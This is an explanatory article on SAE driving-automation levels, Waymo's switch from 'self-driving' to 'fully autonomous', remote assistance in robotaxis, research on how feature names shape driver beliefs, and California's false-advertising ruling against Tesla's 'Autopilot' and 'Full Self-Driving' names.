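# Waymo's 2021 decision to drop "self-driving" and the dispute over what to call automated cars

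## The SAE levels, and why the standard avoids both "self-driving" and "autonomous"

Driving automation ranges from cruise control that keeps its distance from the car ahead to taxis with no human driver, and companies, engineers and governments disagree about what to call it. In January 2021 Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs such taxis, announced that it would call its technology "fully autonomous" instead of "self-driving", because carmakers were using "self-driving" for systems that a person must supervise. The field's main engineering standard advises against both "self-driving" and "autonomous".

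That standard is J3016, published by SAE International, an association of more than 128,000 engineers and technical experts. SAE first issued it in January 2014, adapting a scheme that Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute had published the year before. SAE drafted the 2021 edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems*, with the International Organization for Standardization and did not replace it until September 2026. That edition matters most here, mainly because of three of its definitions.

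### The task, the fallback and the domain

The dynamic driving task is the real-time work of driving: steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens on it, planning manoeuvres, and signalling to other people with lights or horn. It doesn't include deciding where to go or when to leave, so a passenger who gives a taxi an address performs none of it. A system counts as driving automation only if it performs some or all of this task continuously. Automatic emergency braking doesn't qualify because it acts only briefly and doesn't change the driver's role. Conventional cruise control doesn't qualify either, because it holds a speed without responding to anything outside the car. A car with only these features is at Level 0.

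The fallback is what must happen when the system fails or reaches its limits. Either a person takes over, or the car reaches what SAE calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. In one of SAE's examples, a driverless car with a fault turns on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and summons help. SAE treats the driving task and the fallback as separate abilities because a system may handle a traffic jam well and still need a human when a radar sensor fails.

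The operational design domain is the set of conditions the maker designed the system for, such as types of road, speeds, weather, hours of the day, or a mapped area. It can be very small. One example in the standard is a vehicle that works only on a military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

### Six levels from two questions

The SAE levels depend on who performs the driving task. At Level 0, the human does all of it. At Level 1, the system steers or controls speed, but not both. At Level 2, the system does both, but the human still has to watch the road and supervise. Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance ("driver support" in SAE's vocabulary), and the human remains the driver at both.

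From Level 3 upward, an automated driving system performs the whole driving task while it is engaged, and the levels differ first in who handles the fallback. At Level 3, a person must stay ready to take over when the system alerts them. At Levels 4 and 5, the system handles its own failures, and anyone in the car is a passenger. Level 4 systems operate only within a limited domain, a restriction that Level 5 removes.

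| Level and its name in the 2021 text | Steering and speed | Watching and responding | Fallback | Domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Human | Human | Human | Not applicable |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Human and system share | Human | Human | Limited |
| 2, Partial Driving Automation | System | Human | Human | Limited |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | System | System | Human, when alerted | Limited |
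| 4, High Driving Automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

"Unlimited" is not quite literal. A Level 5 car must be able to drive wherever a typically skilled person reasonably could within its region of the world, so it may stop and wait out a white-out snowstorm. SAE would also accept a Level 5 car that operates only in the United States, provided the restriction is legal or commercial rather than technical.

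### What the number describes

An SAE level applies to the feature engaged at a given moment, not to the car. The same vehicle might offer adaptive cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam system at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4.

The level also describes the role the design gives the human, even if the human doesn't perform it. In SAE's terms, someone who falls asleep while using a Level 3 system is still responsible for the fallback. The manufacturer assigns the level, and SAE International holds that no complete set of tests could verify it from outside.

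The level number therefore doesn't measure safety or skill. SAE calls the levels "nominal, rather than ordinal", meaning that they name different divisions of labour and that Level 4 is not "better" than Level 2. Its most persuasive example is the driverless airport shuttle, which has run at Level 4 on enclosed tracks for decades. A Level 3 system that copes with mixed traffic and bad weather on open roads is much harder to build.

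### A Tesla and a Waymo taxi

The standard names neither company, but its definitions are enough to classify both companies' systems. Suppose a Tesla driver engages Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the company's most capable driver-assistance package, and the car crosses a city without the driver touching the wheel or the pedals. The feature is still at Level 2. Tesla requires the driver to watch the road and intervene, and watching the road is part of the driving task, so the driver was doing part of the driving throughout the trip. However many such trips the car completed, the feature would remain at Level 2 unless Tesla designed it to work without supervision and told its customers so.

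A Waymo taxi with no driver is at Level 4. The system does all the driving and handles the fallback if something goes wrong, so nobody aboard has to drive or take over. SAE International illustrates Level 4 with a driverless ride-hailing vehicle that serves customers inside a fixed area. Such a vehicle is not Level 5 because it is limited to that area. *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation...* (Božović, 2026), an explainer in Engadget, starts from this distinction.

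When a company tests a Level 4 system with a safety driver at the wheel, a bystander sees a person watching while the car drives, just as in the Tesla. SAE still classes the test car as Level 4, because the level depends on the maker's intention for the finished product. A carmaker probably couldn't describe a supervised feature in customers' hands as Level 4 under test, since SAE derives the roles from both the design and the instructions to the user, and an instruction to supervise makes the user a driver. Still, the classification depends heavily on the manufacturer's word.

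Suppose a driverless Level 4 car stops for an object in its lane, and a person watching remotely through its cameras sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. SAE calls this remote assistance, and the car stays at Level 4 because the system still does all the driving. But if the design relies on that person to take over the steering and braking as the fallback, the feature is at Level 3.

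### The deprecated terms

Section 7 of the 2021 text lists deprecated terms, which SAE International advises against using. SAE says that some are imprecise and therefore misleading, and that people often misapply them to Level 1 and 2 systems.

"Self-driving" fails because its meaning depends on the speaker's unstated assumptions about "driving" and "driver". SAE finds people using it for cars with no driver present, for situations where no user is performing the driving task, and for situations where a system performs any part of that task. The Waymo taxi with nobody in the front seats is self-driving in all three senses. The supervised Tesla is self-driving only in the loosest sense, which also covers any car with adaptive cruise control. A company can therefore use the word truthfully in one sense while its customers understand it in another.

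SAE's case against "autonomous" is longer and more uneven. Roboticists used the word for systems able and authorized to make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, but over time it came to mean little more than "automated". This broader use hides whether a vehicle depends on outside communication for important functions, in which case SAE would call it "cooperative". SAE adds that in law autonomy means self-government, whereas automated driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users. It also points out that some people reserve "autonomous" for Level 5, while others apply it to every level, and that some American state laws have set the threshold at about Level 3.

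The argument from self-government is the weakest of these, since hardly anyone takes "autonomous" to mean that a driverless taxi makes its own laws. Dependence on outside help is a better objection. A car can satisfy every condition for Level 4 and still call on a remote assistant when it meets unexpected roadworks, so a Level 4 car is not necessarily autonomous in the strict sense. SAE concedes that some systems may be autonomous if they perform all their functions on their own.

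SAE International also rejects "fully automated" for Level 4 vehicles confined to a city centre, because only a Level 5 car could take a non-driver everywhere a driver can go in an ordinary car. SAE's example is a low-speed vehicle, but the same reason applies to any taxi with a limited service area.

SAE also advises against the milder "automated vehicle". It wants the adjective to describe the driving rather than the vehicle, partly because one car can have features at several levels and partly because the phrase doesn't distinguish cars that a human can also drive from cars built only for a system to drive. It recommends "Level [3, 4, or 5] ADS-operated vehicle", where ADS stands for automated driving system, or for the lower levels "Level [1 or 2] driving automation system-engaged vehicle". These terms are exact but seem too cumbersome for branding. They also rely on a fine distinction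 between a "driving automation system", which may be at any level from 1 to 5, and an "automated driving system", which can only be at levels 3 to 5. Because the two names are so similar, SAE advises writers to abbreviate the second as much as possible.

### Earlier and later editions

This advice predates Waymo's decision. SAE International's *J3016 JUN2018* (2018), the edition in force in January 2021, already deprecated "self-driving", "autonomous" and "automated vehicle" in nearly identical language, and called "fully automated" incorrect for a Level 4 vehicle confined to a city centre. Waymo therefore replaced one deprecated term with another. The definition of remote assistance is newer. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists terms for remote support among the main changes in that year's revision, along with a clearer line between Levels 3 and 4.

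SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving Systems* (2014) noted, without objecting, that "autonomous" and "self-driving" covered some or all of the top three levels. The 2018 edition advised against such language, but SAE has not always followed its own advice. SAE International's *SAE updates J3016 automated driving graphic* (2019), which introduced a chart for consumers, described Level 5 as "full vehicle autonomy".

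The current edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* appeared in September 2026. It keeps the numbers 0 to 5 but replaces the short names with descriptions of what the human has to do. Level 2, formerly "Partial Driving Automation", is now driver support for steering and speed, with continual supervision necessary. Level 4, formerly "High Driving Automation", is now automated driving under defined conditions, with no human driving needed to mitigate risk. SAE stresses that these descriptions are not the definitions, which it sets out separately. The scope statement uses neither "self-driving" nor "autonomous". It also doesn't mention the list of deprecated terms, so it is unclear from the statement whether SAE has kept that list.

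### The levels as a guide for the public

SAE's own magazine called the classification "perpetually controversial" in *Amending the Automated-driving 'Constitution'* (2021). Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) describe the main complaint in *A Taxonomic Odyssey*. SAE wrote the levels for experts, but ordinary people encounter them in the news and when they shop for a car, and they have the most trouble understanding the middle levels, which cover the cars on sale. People also read the numbers as a ranking, although SAE calls the levels "nominal".

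Their own evidence is modest, consisting of a three-hour workshop with seven experts in 2023, backed by a reading of media coverage and owners' manuals. Harms and colleagues had earlier found that 92% of European consumers thought they could already buy a self-driving car, when no car with a Level 3 system had yet reached the European market. Those consumers were mistaken, but the finding doesn't show that the levels misled them. Advertising may have misled them more, and Harms and colleagues also found that drivers feel less responsible for safety when a system's name contains "auto" than when it contains "assist".

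A mistake in the paper may be better evidence that the scheme is hard to use, because car buyers are likely to struggle with distinctions that specialists get wrong. Kim and colleagues class lane keeping assistance as Level 1, but SAE leaves it outside the levels because it intervenes only momentarily. SAE reserves Level 1 for systems that steer continuously, such as lane centring.

SAE International answers in its 2026 text that the document provides a taxonomy and definitions and "is not a safety standard". In the 2021 edition, SAE similarly said that the document set no requirements and did not judge performance. This is a fair reply to anyone who treats Level 4 as a safety certificate. It is a weaker reply to the complaint about audience, because SAE also lists "media, and public discourse" among the fields the document should serve.

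Kim and colleagues admit that replacing the levels is harder than criticising them. In 2021 the Federal Highway Research Institute, the German body whose scheme SAE had adapted, proposed one alternative for ordinary users. It has three driving modes, "assisted", "automated" and "autonomous", and uses the last for driving in which the vehicle needs no human intervention.

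## Waymo's change from "self-driving" to "fully autonomous"

Waymo used "self-driving" freely for its first four years. When Google's car project became a separate company in December 2016, Waymo (2016) described a 2015 trip in which Steve Mahan, who is legally blind, rode alone through Austin, and called it the world's "first fully-self driven car ride". In 2017 the company started a public education campaign called Let's Talk Self-Driving.

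Waymo's *New AP Stylebook Guidance Clarifies Language We Use About Self-Driving*, a campaign page from before the change, set a house rule of writing "fully self-driving" when referring to Waymo, so that readers wouldn't confuse its cars with ones that need a driver. The rule was weak because Tesla sold an option with almost the same name, "full self-driving capability." KVIA's *Self-driving pioneer Waymo dumps the term ‘self-driving’*, a CNN report, reported that the option cost $10,000 and that the vast majority of Tesla drivers couldn't use it yet.

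In a January 2021 blog post, Waymo said it would stop using "self-driving" and instead say "fully autonomous driving technology". CDLLife's *Waymo drops term “self-driving” from autonomous driving technology* dates the post to January 6. Waymo also renamed its campaign Let's Talk Autonomous Driving.

### Two arguments that don't quite fit together

Waymo's *Why you'll hear us saying fully autonomous driving tech from now on* mainly argues that some carmakers give the public a false impression of what their cars can do by applying "self-driving" to driver assistance. Drivers with that impression unknowingly take risks, such as letting go of the steering wheel. Waymo argues that standard terms across companies would reduce both misunderstanding and deaths.

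Waymo named no carmaker, but readers almost certainly understood it to mean Tesla. Two months earlier, KVIA reports, a Twitter user had asked Waymo whether its technology was orders of magnitude ahead of "the more vocal competitor with a misleading branding", and Waymo replied "Yes". "Autonomous" was a shrewd choice against Tesla, which had disclaimed the word. GearBrain's *Why Waymo no longer calls its autonomous cars 'self-driving'* quoted Tesla's statement that its upgrades "do not make the vehicle autonomous".

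Waymo also had a commercial motive. Engadget's *Waymo will no longer use the term 'self-driving' to describe its tech* cited a survey in which 48% of Americans said they would never get into a fully autonomous taxi. That reluctance gives Waymo good reason to avoid being associated with other companies' crashes, whether or not the new wording saves lives.

Waymo published statements from six partner organisations. Marc Ashton, who ran the Foundation for Blind Children, said the distinction between the two terms conveyed the freedom of clients who could now travel as independently as sighted people. Jonathan Adkins of the Governors Highway Safety Association praised "accurate terminology". Mothers Against Drunk Driving welcomed the campaign but did not discuss either term. The organisations were already allies of the campaign, so their support is weak evidence that the new term was clearer.

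The campaign's own post, quoted by CDLLife, added a second argument, that "Waymo's vehicles don't drive themselves." According to the post, Waymo automates the task of driving, and "autonomous driving" describes that more accurately. SAE similarly prefers an adjective that describes the driving and not the vehicle, but that reasoning leads to "automated driving", and it's hard to see why a car that doesn't drive itself should count as autonomous. The second argument also undercuts the first, that carmakers use "self-driving" inaccurately for driver assistance. If that use is inaccurate, there must be an accurate one, and the obvious candidate is a taxi with nobody at the wheel. Waymo itself wrote, on an undated page of the renamed campaign, that the cars had "self-driven" for more than 10 million miles.

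*'Self-driving' term needs to be removed from AV lingo* (2021), an article in the truckers' magazine Land Line, supported Waymo's decision but misunderstood it. It praised Waymo for shelving the word until its vehicles "are actually self-driving", although Waymo was already carrying passengers in part of Phoenix without human drivers.

### The industry's answers

Chris Urmson, the chief executive of Aurora, which was developing driverless trucks and cars, agreed that the industry needed clear language but declined to change his own. In a statement carried by CDLLife, he objected to renaming technology "based on misleading marketing efforts of other companies" and said Aurora would instead distinguish technologies that drive a vehicle from those that assist a driver. Aurora was still using the term "self-driving" in February 2026, when *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano,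 2026), a reply to an inquiry from Senator Edward Markey, gave the company's mission as delivering "the benefits of self-driving technology".

Urmson's position has practical merit, because if a company drops a word that a rival misuses, the public goes on hearing it only from the rival. Something like this seems to have happened. In January 2022 the industry's main American lobby group, the Self-Driving Coalition for Safer Streets, which Waymo had helped to found, became the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association. Global Fleet's *Leading trade association drops ‘self-driving’ monicker in favour of ‘Autonomous Vehicle’* (2022) described the change as a further retreat from a word that, according to observers, Tesla had monopolised. But Tesla was using the word prominently before Waymo dropped it, so Waymo's decision can't fully explain why Tesla came to dominate its use.

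Jalopnik's *Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association's New Name Distances It From Tesla And Self-Driving* welcomed the move away from "self-driving" but said the replacement term could still confuse people.

### What "fully" means

Waymo appealed to "standard terminology", but SAE advised against both "autonomous" and "self-driving". "Fully" also conflicts with SAE's usage, which reserved the word for Level 5 cars, those not confined to one area. In January 2021 Waymo's driverless service covered a limited part of Phoenix. By February 2026 it covered six metropolitan areas, which made it far more useful to passengers, but it was still Level 4.

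Waymo can answer that "fully" describes the trip, since the system performs the entire dynamic driving task from pickup to destination and no one in the car performs any of it. That is a natural reading, and probably the one most passengers would give, but SAE's reading concerns where the car can go. Waymo now specifies the level itself. Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, told a Senate committee that the company provides "fully autonomous, Level 4 trips" (Peña, 2026, *Written Testimony*). Readers who know the levels can't mistake that for Level 5, but they also have little need for the words "fully autonomous" once they are told the level.

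The education campaign was less careful about SAE's automation levels. Its page on the AP Stylebook had listed Level 3 among the systems whose driver must stay "constantly vigilant", but SAE's definition allows a Level 3 user to stop watching the road until the system prompts them to take over.

### Remote assistance

SAE's better objection to "autonomous" is that a car may depend on outside help, and Waymo's cars do receive it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that when the driving system meets something ambiguous, it sends a question to a remote agent and then uses or rejects the reply. Agents don't continuously monitor particular cars. In a letter to Senator Markey, Ryan McNamara of Waymo wrote that the work ranges from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and that the system resolves the vast majority of its requests before an agent answers.

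About 70 agents were on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars giving over 400,000 rides a week. That is roughly 43 cars per agent, far too many for agents to supervise them as a Tesla driver supervises a Tesla. It is also a little under two minutes of agent time per ride at most. Since McNamara said an exchange typically lasts only seconds, agents could be handling several exchanges per ride or hardly any.

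Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies, including Waymo, how often their cars consulted remote staff and how often the staff's input changed a car's plan. None would disclose either figure. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report from Markey's office, concluded that frequent help would undermine the companies' "claims about autonomy". McNamara had argued in an earlier letter that the number of requests reveals little about the system's performance, because so many of them need no answer. That is a fair point, but it doesn't justify withholding the share of exchanges that changed the car's plan. McNamara cited trade secrecy as the reason for withholding that figure.

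All of this is consistent with the Level 4 classification. Under SAE's definitions, which McNamara's letter cites, a system that receives advice is still performing the driving task. Waymo (2025) announced that the testing company TÜV SÜD had audited the programme, and according to McNamara the auditors examined whether the agents' work was remote assistance or remote driving. One tool, which Waymo had never used outside training, comes close to remote driving. It lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to creep onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, with the steering at fixed angles.

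A case in Austin is harder to reconcile with the word "autonomous". On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the system then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

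The system stopped correctly before it sent its question, then accepted an answer it could have rejected. The car kept control of its steering and brakes, as Level 4 requires, but the manoeuvre depended on the mistaken judgment of a person some thousand miles away. One incident can't show how often this happens, but it does show that "always in control", a phrase Waymo uses on its website, describes the driving task more accurately than the decisions behind it.

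Peña's written testimony in February 2026 didn't mention remote assistance, but under questioning Peña told the senators that some of the agents work in the Philippines, as SFist's *Some Waymo Robotaxis Get Assistance From Remote Workers in the Philippines* (2026) reported. McNamara's letter later gave the share as about half. The newsletter Changing Lanes defended remote assistance by comparing it to air traffic control, in which a controller on the ground gives guidance and the pilot flies. The comparison is helpful, but an airliner isn't considered autonomous just because the controller doesn't fly it.

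### Who followed

Waymo has been consistent in its change of wording. Peña's testimony contains "self-driving" only in the title of the hearing, and McNamara's letter uses "fully autonomous" throughout. In mid-2026 Waymo was still contrasting its technology with the "'self-driving' features" that other companies promote. The exceptions are in older material, such as the campaign page with the rule about "fully self-driving", which was still online in 2026.

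The press mostly kept using "self-driving". Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) referred to Waymo's "self-driving cars", and Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), a Reuters story, called the company Alphabet's "self-driving unit". The AP Stylebook guidance that Waymo's campaign once celebrated allowed "self-driving" as another name for autonomous vehicles. Senators titled their 2026 hearing "The Future of Self-Driving Cars", but one witness, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith, preferred the engineers' term. Smith (2026), in *Written Testimony of Professor Bryant Walker Smith*, headed the document as testimony for a hearing "on Automated Driving". Britain kept the term "self-driving" and regulated its use.

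Waymo had adopted "fully autonomous" to distinguish itself from Tesla, but five years later Tesla was using the phrase too. In a March 2026 reply to Senator Markey, Tesla said it had operated a "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025. This service is different from the supervised system in customers' cars, and Tesla says an automated driving system performs the driving task. But Tesla's remote operators may, as a last resort, take direct control of a car at up to 10 miles per hour, which Waymo says its own agents never do.

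### Do names change what drivers believe?

Waymo's argument depends on its causal chain, and the evidence is strongest for the link between names and beliefs. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers, surveyed more than 2,000 drivers about the names of five Level 2 systems then on the market: Autopilot, Traffic Jam Assist, Super Cruise, Driving Assistant Plus and ProPilot Assist. Each driver answered questions about two randomly chosen names without being told the brand or anything else about the systems.

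In IIHS's *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems* (2019), 48% of people asked about Autopilot thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names. Six per cent thought it would be all right to nap with Autopilot, compared with 3% for the others. The survey didn't tell people the brands, but some of the gap may still reflect what they had already heard about Tesla's Autopilot. Names can also lead people to underestimate a system. No more than a third thought hands-off driving was safe with Super Cruise, the only one of the five systems that tracked the driver's gaze with a camera instead of checking for hands on the wheel.

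An experiment for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety avoided the problem of reputation by using invented names. Singer and Jenness (2020), in *Impact of Information on Consumer Understanding of a Partially Automated Driving System*, recruited 90 drivers around Washington, DC, none of whom had driven with a Level 2 system. They all drove the same Cadillac with its logos covered. The researchers told some drivers that the system was called "DriveAssist" and others that it was called "AutonoDrive", and trained them with a printed guide, a video or a demonstration on the road. The drivers filled in questionnaires before and after driving about 31 miles of freeway.

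The name was not the only thing that varied. Both versions gave the same safety information, but the AutonoDrive guide showed a smiling driver with hands behind head, and the narrator of the AutonoDrive video read the limitations quickly and flatly. The experiment therefore tested a whole style of marketing. Its effect on beliefs was large, as these figures from AAA Carolinas' *New Research Shows Automaker Marketing May Lead to Overconfidence* show:

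| Belief about the system | AutonoDrive | DriveAssist |
|---|---|---|
| It would make me more comfortable eating while driving | 65% | 27% |
| It would make me more comfortable using a handheld phone | 45% | 13% |
| It can act to avoid a car that steers into it from the side | 42% | 4% |
| It can slow down for a tight curve by itself | 56% | 27% |

The AutonoDrive group was significantly more confident on all eight questions about avoiding collisions. Singer and Jenness asked many questions and used one-tailed tests where they expected this result, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single finding. The marketing inflated what drivers thought the car could do, but 88 of the 90 still correctly said that they had to watch the road and be ready to take over.

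The researchers chose "AutonoDrive" because it suggests autonomous driving. Their result is a reason not to call a driver-assistance system "autonomous", which fits Waymo's position, but it doesn't show that "autonomous" is any clearer than "self-driving". Neither study compared the two terms or tested Waymo's remedy, which assumes that buyers of other companies' cars will be less confused if a taxi company changes its own vocabulary.

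### From belief to behaviour

Driving the car did not correct the false beliefs. The DriveAssist group had been given a modest name for the system and sober training. Even so, the share who wrongly thought that it would definitely or probably slow down for a tight curve if the set speed was too high rose from 27% before the drive to 62% afterwards. The drive, an uneventful half-hour on a quiet freeway, had apparently persuaded many of them that it would.

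An earlier experiment had a different result. Beggiato and Krems (2013), reviewed by Singer and Jenness, gave 51 people accurate, incomplete or falsely negative descriptions of adaptive cruise control, and their beliefs became more accurate over three simulator drives. The situations the drivers encountered may explain the difference. In a later road study, the same researchers and two colleagues found that people tended to forget limitations they had read about but never experienced.

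The main differences in driver behaviour that Singer and Jenness summarise depended on the training method rather than the branding. Drivers who had seen a demonstration kept their hands and feet away from the controls longest and were least likely to respond promptly when the system unexpectedly handed back control. A German simulator study they cite is more favourable to Waymo's argument. Körber, Baseler and Bengler (2018) gave people introductory material that either raised or lowered their trust in a Level 3 system. The more trusting group looked away from the road more, reacted more slowly in an emergency and was more likely to crash. But the trust came from the introductory material rather than a product name, and the crashes were simulated.

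Owners' habits on real roads also vary by system. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* found that Super Cruise and Autopilot users were more likely than ProPILOT Assist users to do things that took their hands off the wheel or eyes off the road. The systems differ in both name and how they recall a driver's attention, and the survey can't separate the effects of these two differences.

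The link between a system's name and actual crashes is the weakest. The 2019 IIHS report mentioned fatal Tesla crashes in which Autopilot was on and the car detected no hands on the wheel. Those drivers may have trusted the system because of its name, but they may equally have come to trust it by using it, as the DriveAssist group did in 35 minutes.

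## California's case against Tesla over "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving"

Tesla has used the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving Capability" since 2016. Electrek's *FSD false advertising case* says Tesla long justified "Autopilot" by comparing it to an aircraft's autopilot, which does most of the flying but still needs a pilot. That comparison doesn't fit "Full Self-Driving", which came with a much bigger promise. In October 2016 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told a press conference that every car leaving the factory had the hardware for "Level 5 Autonomy", the top SAE level.

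By 2021 Tesla's website described a system designed for short and long trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat". According to the site, the owner could get in and say nothing, and the car would look up the destination in the owner's calendar, drive there and park itself. Autopilot and Full Self-Driving were both Level 2 systems, and Tesla added in small print that the features required active supervision and did not make the car autonomous.

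### How the case began

Two advocacy groups, the Center for Auto Safety and Consumer Watchdog (2018), asked California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to investigate how Tesla advertised Autopilot. They asked again a year later in *Request for Investigation of Deceptive and Unfair Practices in Advertising and Marketing* (2019). The DMV, which licenses carmakers and dealers, opened a review in May 2021. Its rules allow it to discipline a company that advertises a car as autonomous when it isn't. The federal road safety regulator has no authority over vehicle advertising, as the Los Angeles Times' *DMV probing whether Tesla violates state regulations with self-driving claims* noted at the time.

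Because the DMV accepted that Autopilot and Full Self-Driving were Level 2, Tesla could let customers try new software on city streets without reporting the data that Waymo and other companies testing automated cars had to provide. Electrek's *Tesla’s DMV self-driving false advertising case must go to trial* (2024) reported that Tesla was telling the public something different from what it told the DMV.

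The DMV's press releases date its formal accusation against Tesla to November 2023, but the department served the original accusation on 28 July 2022. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* says that the DMV spent about a year researching the case before it asked for a hearing, and that it set out its charges again in a motion filed on 20 November 2023. The press releases probably refer to that motion.

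California DMV's *In the Matter of the Accusation Against Tesla Inc* (2022) charged Tesla over the two names, the "no action" sentence and the description of the calendar-guided trip. It argued that the names, besides identifying products, amounted to a claim to buyers that the cars would operate as autonomous vehicles. State law forbids "untrue or misleading" statements in vehicle advertising, and the DMV had to prove that Tesla had made such statements.

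In June 2024 Tesla asked the administrative law judge, Juliet Cox, to dismiss the case before a hearing. Cox refused, without ruling on the merits, because Tesla hadn't shown that the DMV would be unable to present any relevant evidence. The hearing ran from 21 to 25 July 2025. In licence cases like this one, the judge proposes a decision, which the agency then reviews. Cox issued the proposed decision on 20 November 2025, and the DMV adopted its findings on 16 December.

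### One false name and one ambiguous name

Cox considered Tesla's marketing and surveys of people exposed to it, and reached a different conclusion about each name. In the decision, as quoted by Electrek, Cox called "Full Self-Driving" "actually, unambiguously false and counterfactual". Tesla had argued that "no reasonable person" would take the name literally. The finding fits the SAE definitions, under which a driver who supervises the system is still driving. People also use "self-driving" more loosely, but the word "full" rules that sense out.

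Cox found that Tesla had exploited the ambiguity of "Autopilot", following "a long but unlawful tradition" of misleading consumers while keeping some deniability about the intended meaning. Cox did not find the name "unambiguously false", but did find that a reasonable person could believe a car on Autopilot doesn't need the driver's constant, undivided attention. This is narrower than the DMV's original charge that the name presented the car as autonomous. The finding depends on what people understand by the word, and the insurers' survey of system names supports Cox on this point.

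Tesla defended the "no action" sentence as a statement of what it intended to build. Cox rejected this because the sentence was in the present tense. Nearby text also suggested that only "legal reasons" kept the cars from being fully autonomous, which would have led a reader to think the engineering was finished.

### Tesla's defences

Tesla relied most on its disclosures. It told Cox in 2024 that it had repeatedly warned drivers to supervise the features, and it has since argued that nobody can buy or use them without encountering those warnings. The AAA Foundation experiment lends this some support, since almost every driver knew they had to watch the road, whichever marketing they had seen. The DMV had argued in 2022 that a disclaimer contradicting the label is itself misleading and "does not cure the violation". The law professor Bryant Walker Smith likewise told the Los Angeles Times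 that fine print was a weak defence. The warnings seem more relevant to whether Tesla caused a crash than to whether it advertised honestly, because a name can attract buyers long before they read a manual.

Tesla's lawyers also argued that "capability" meant the car would be able to drive itself after later software updates, not that it already could, according to Claims Journal's *Tesla Must Face Autopilot False Ad Claims by California DMV* (2024). That reading is possible, but software updates would be enough only if the cars had adequate hardware. On an earnings call in 2024, Musk said that Tesla would have to upgrade the "hardware 3" computers of customers who had bought Full Self-Driving.

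In a response filed in late 2023, Tesla said the DMV had known about the name "Autopilot" since 2014 and "Full Self-Driving" since 2016, had never objected, and had therefore given "implicit approval". The advocacy groups' letters support the claim that the DMV knew, because the groups raised the issue three years before the department opened a review. Tesla could fairly complain about the delay, but a regulator's slowness doesn't make an advertisement accurate. The eventual order let Tesla avoid any suspension by changing its marketing.

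In the same filing, Tesla invoked the First Amendment, arguing that California was restricting "truthful and nonmisleading" speech. This argument fails if the names are misleading, so it adds little to Tesla's defence of "Full Self-Driving". It is stronger for "Autopilot", a word that Cox accepted was not plainly false.

After the decision, Tesla said that no customer had come forward with a problem. But the DMV's evidence included user complaints, according to WardsAuto's *Tesla faces sales pause in California amid autonomous probe*. Buyers had also been suing Tesla over its self-driving claims since September 2022. Even a lack of complaints would be weak evidence that no one was misled, since people who misunderstand what a system can do may never find out.

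Tesla hired a polling expert for the hearing, but the survey didn't help its case much. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports that the names left about a third of the buyers polled at least partly confused about what the systems could do. The article is a commentary hostile to Tesla, and "at least partly confused" may include people with minor misconceptions, but a third is still a lot for a poll commissioned by the defence.

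### California's naming law

In 2022, while the case was pending, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1398, which forbids carmakers and dealers to name or market a partial-automation feature in language that would lead a reasonable person to think the car is autonomous. The DMV's accusation instead relied on older, general rules against misleading advertising. The advertisements it listed date from May 2021 to July 2022, before the new law took effect.

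Cox's decision suggests that the older rules covered product names, though Tesla could have cited the new statute as a sign that they did not clearly do so. The statute matters more for future cases because it applies to names directly, so a regulator would not first have to argue that a brand name is a statement about the product.

### Why "(Supervised)" was enough for one name

Cox proposed suspending Tesla's California licences to manufacture and sell vehicles for 30 days. Tesla, whose Fremont factory builds around half a million vehicles a year and employs some 20,000 people, called this "draconian". Cox replied that without such a threat there was no reason to expect Tesla to stop. The DMV was more lenient. It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to act on "Autopilot" before it would suspend the dealer licence (California DMV, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated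 California State Law*, 2025).

Tesla ended Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada in January 2026. It also stopped selling Full Self-Driving for a one-time payment of $8,000 and now offers it only by subscription, at $99 a month. On 17 February, the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that Tesla had stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing and would keep its licences.

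Tesla kept "Full Self-Driving", the name Cox judged more harshly, by adding a qualifier, but dropped "Autopilot", which Cox had found only ambiguous. Timing explains much of this. Tesla had already changed "Full Self-Driving Capability" to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" before the decision, and the DMV accepted that the new name made the need for supervision clear. Tesla had not changed "Autopilot" in the same way. *Tesla engaged in deceptive marketing for Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, judge rules*, a TechCrunch report, described Tesla's choice as dropping that name or shipping new software.

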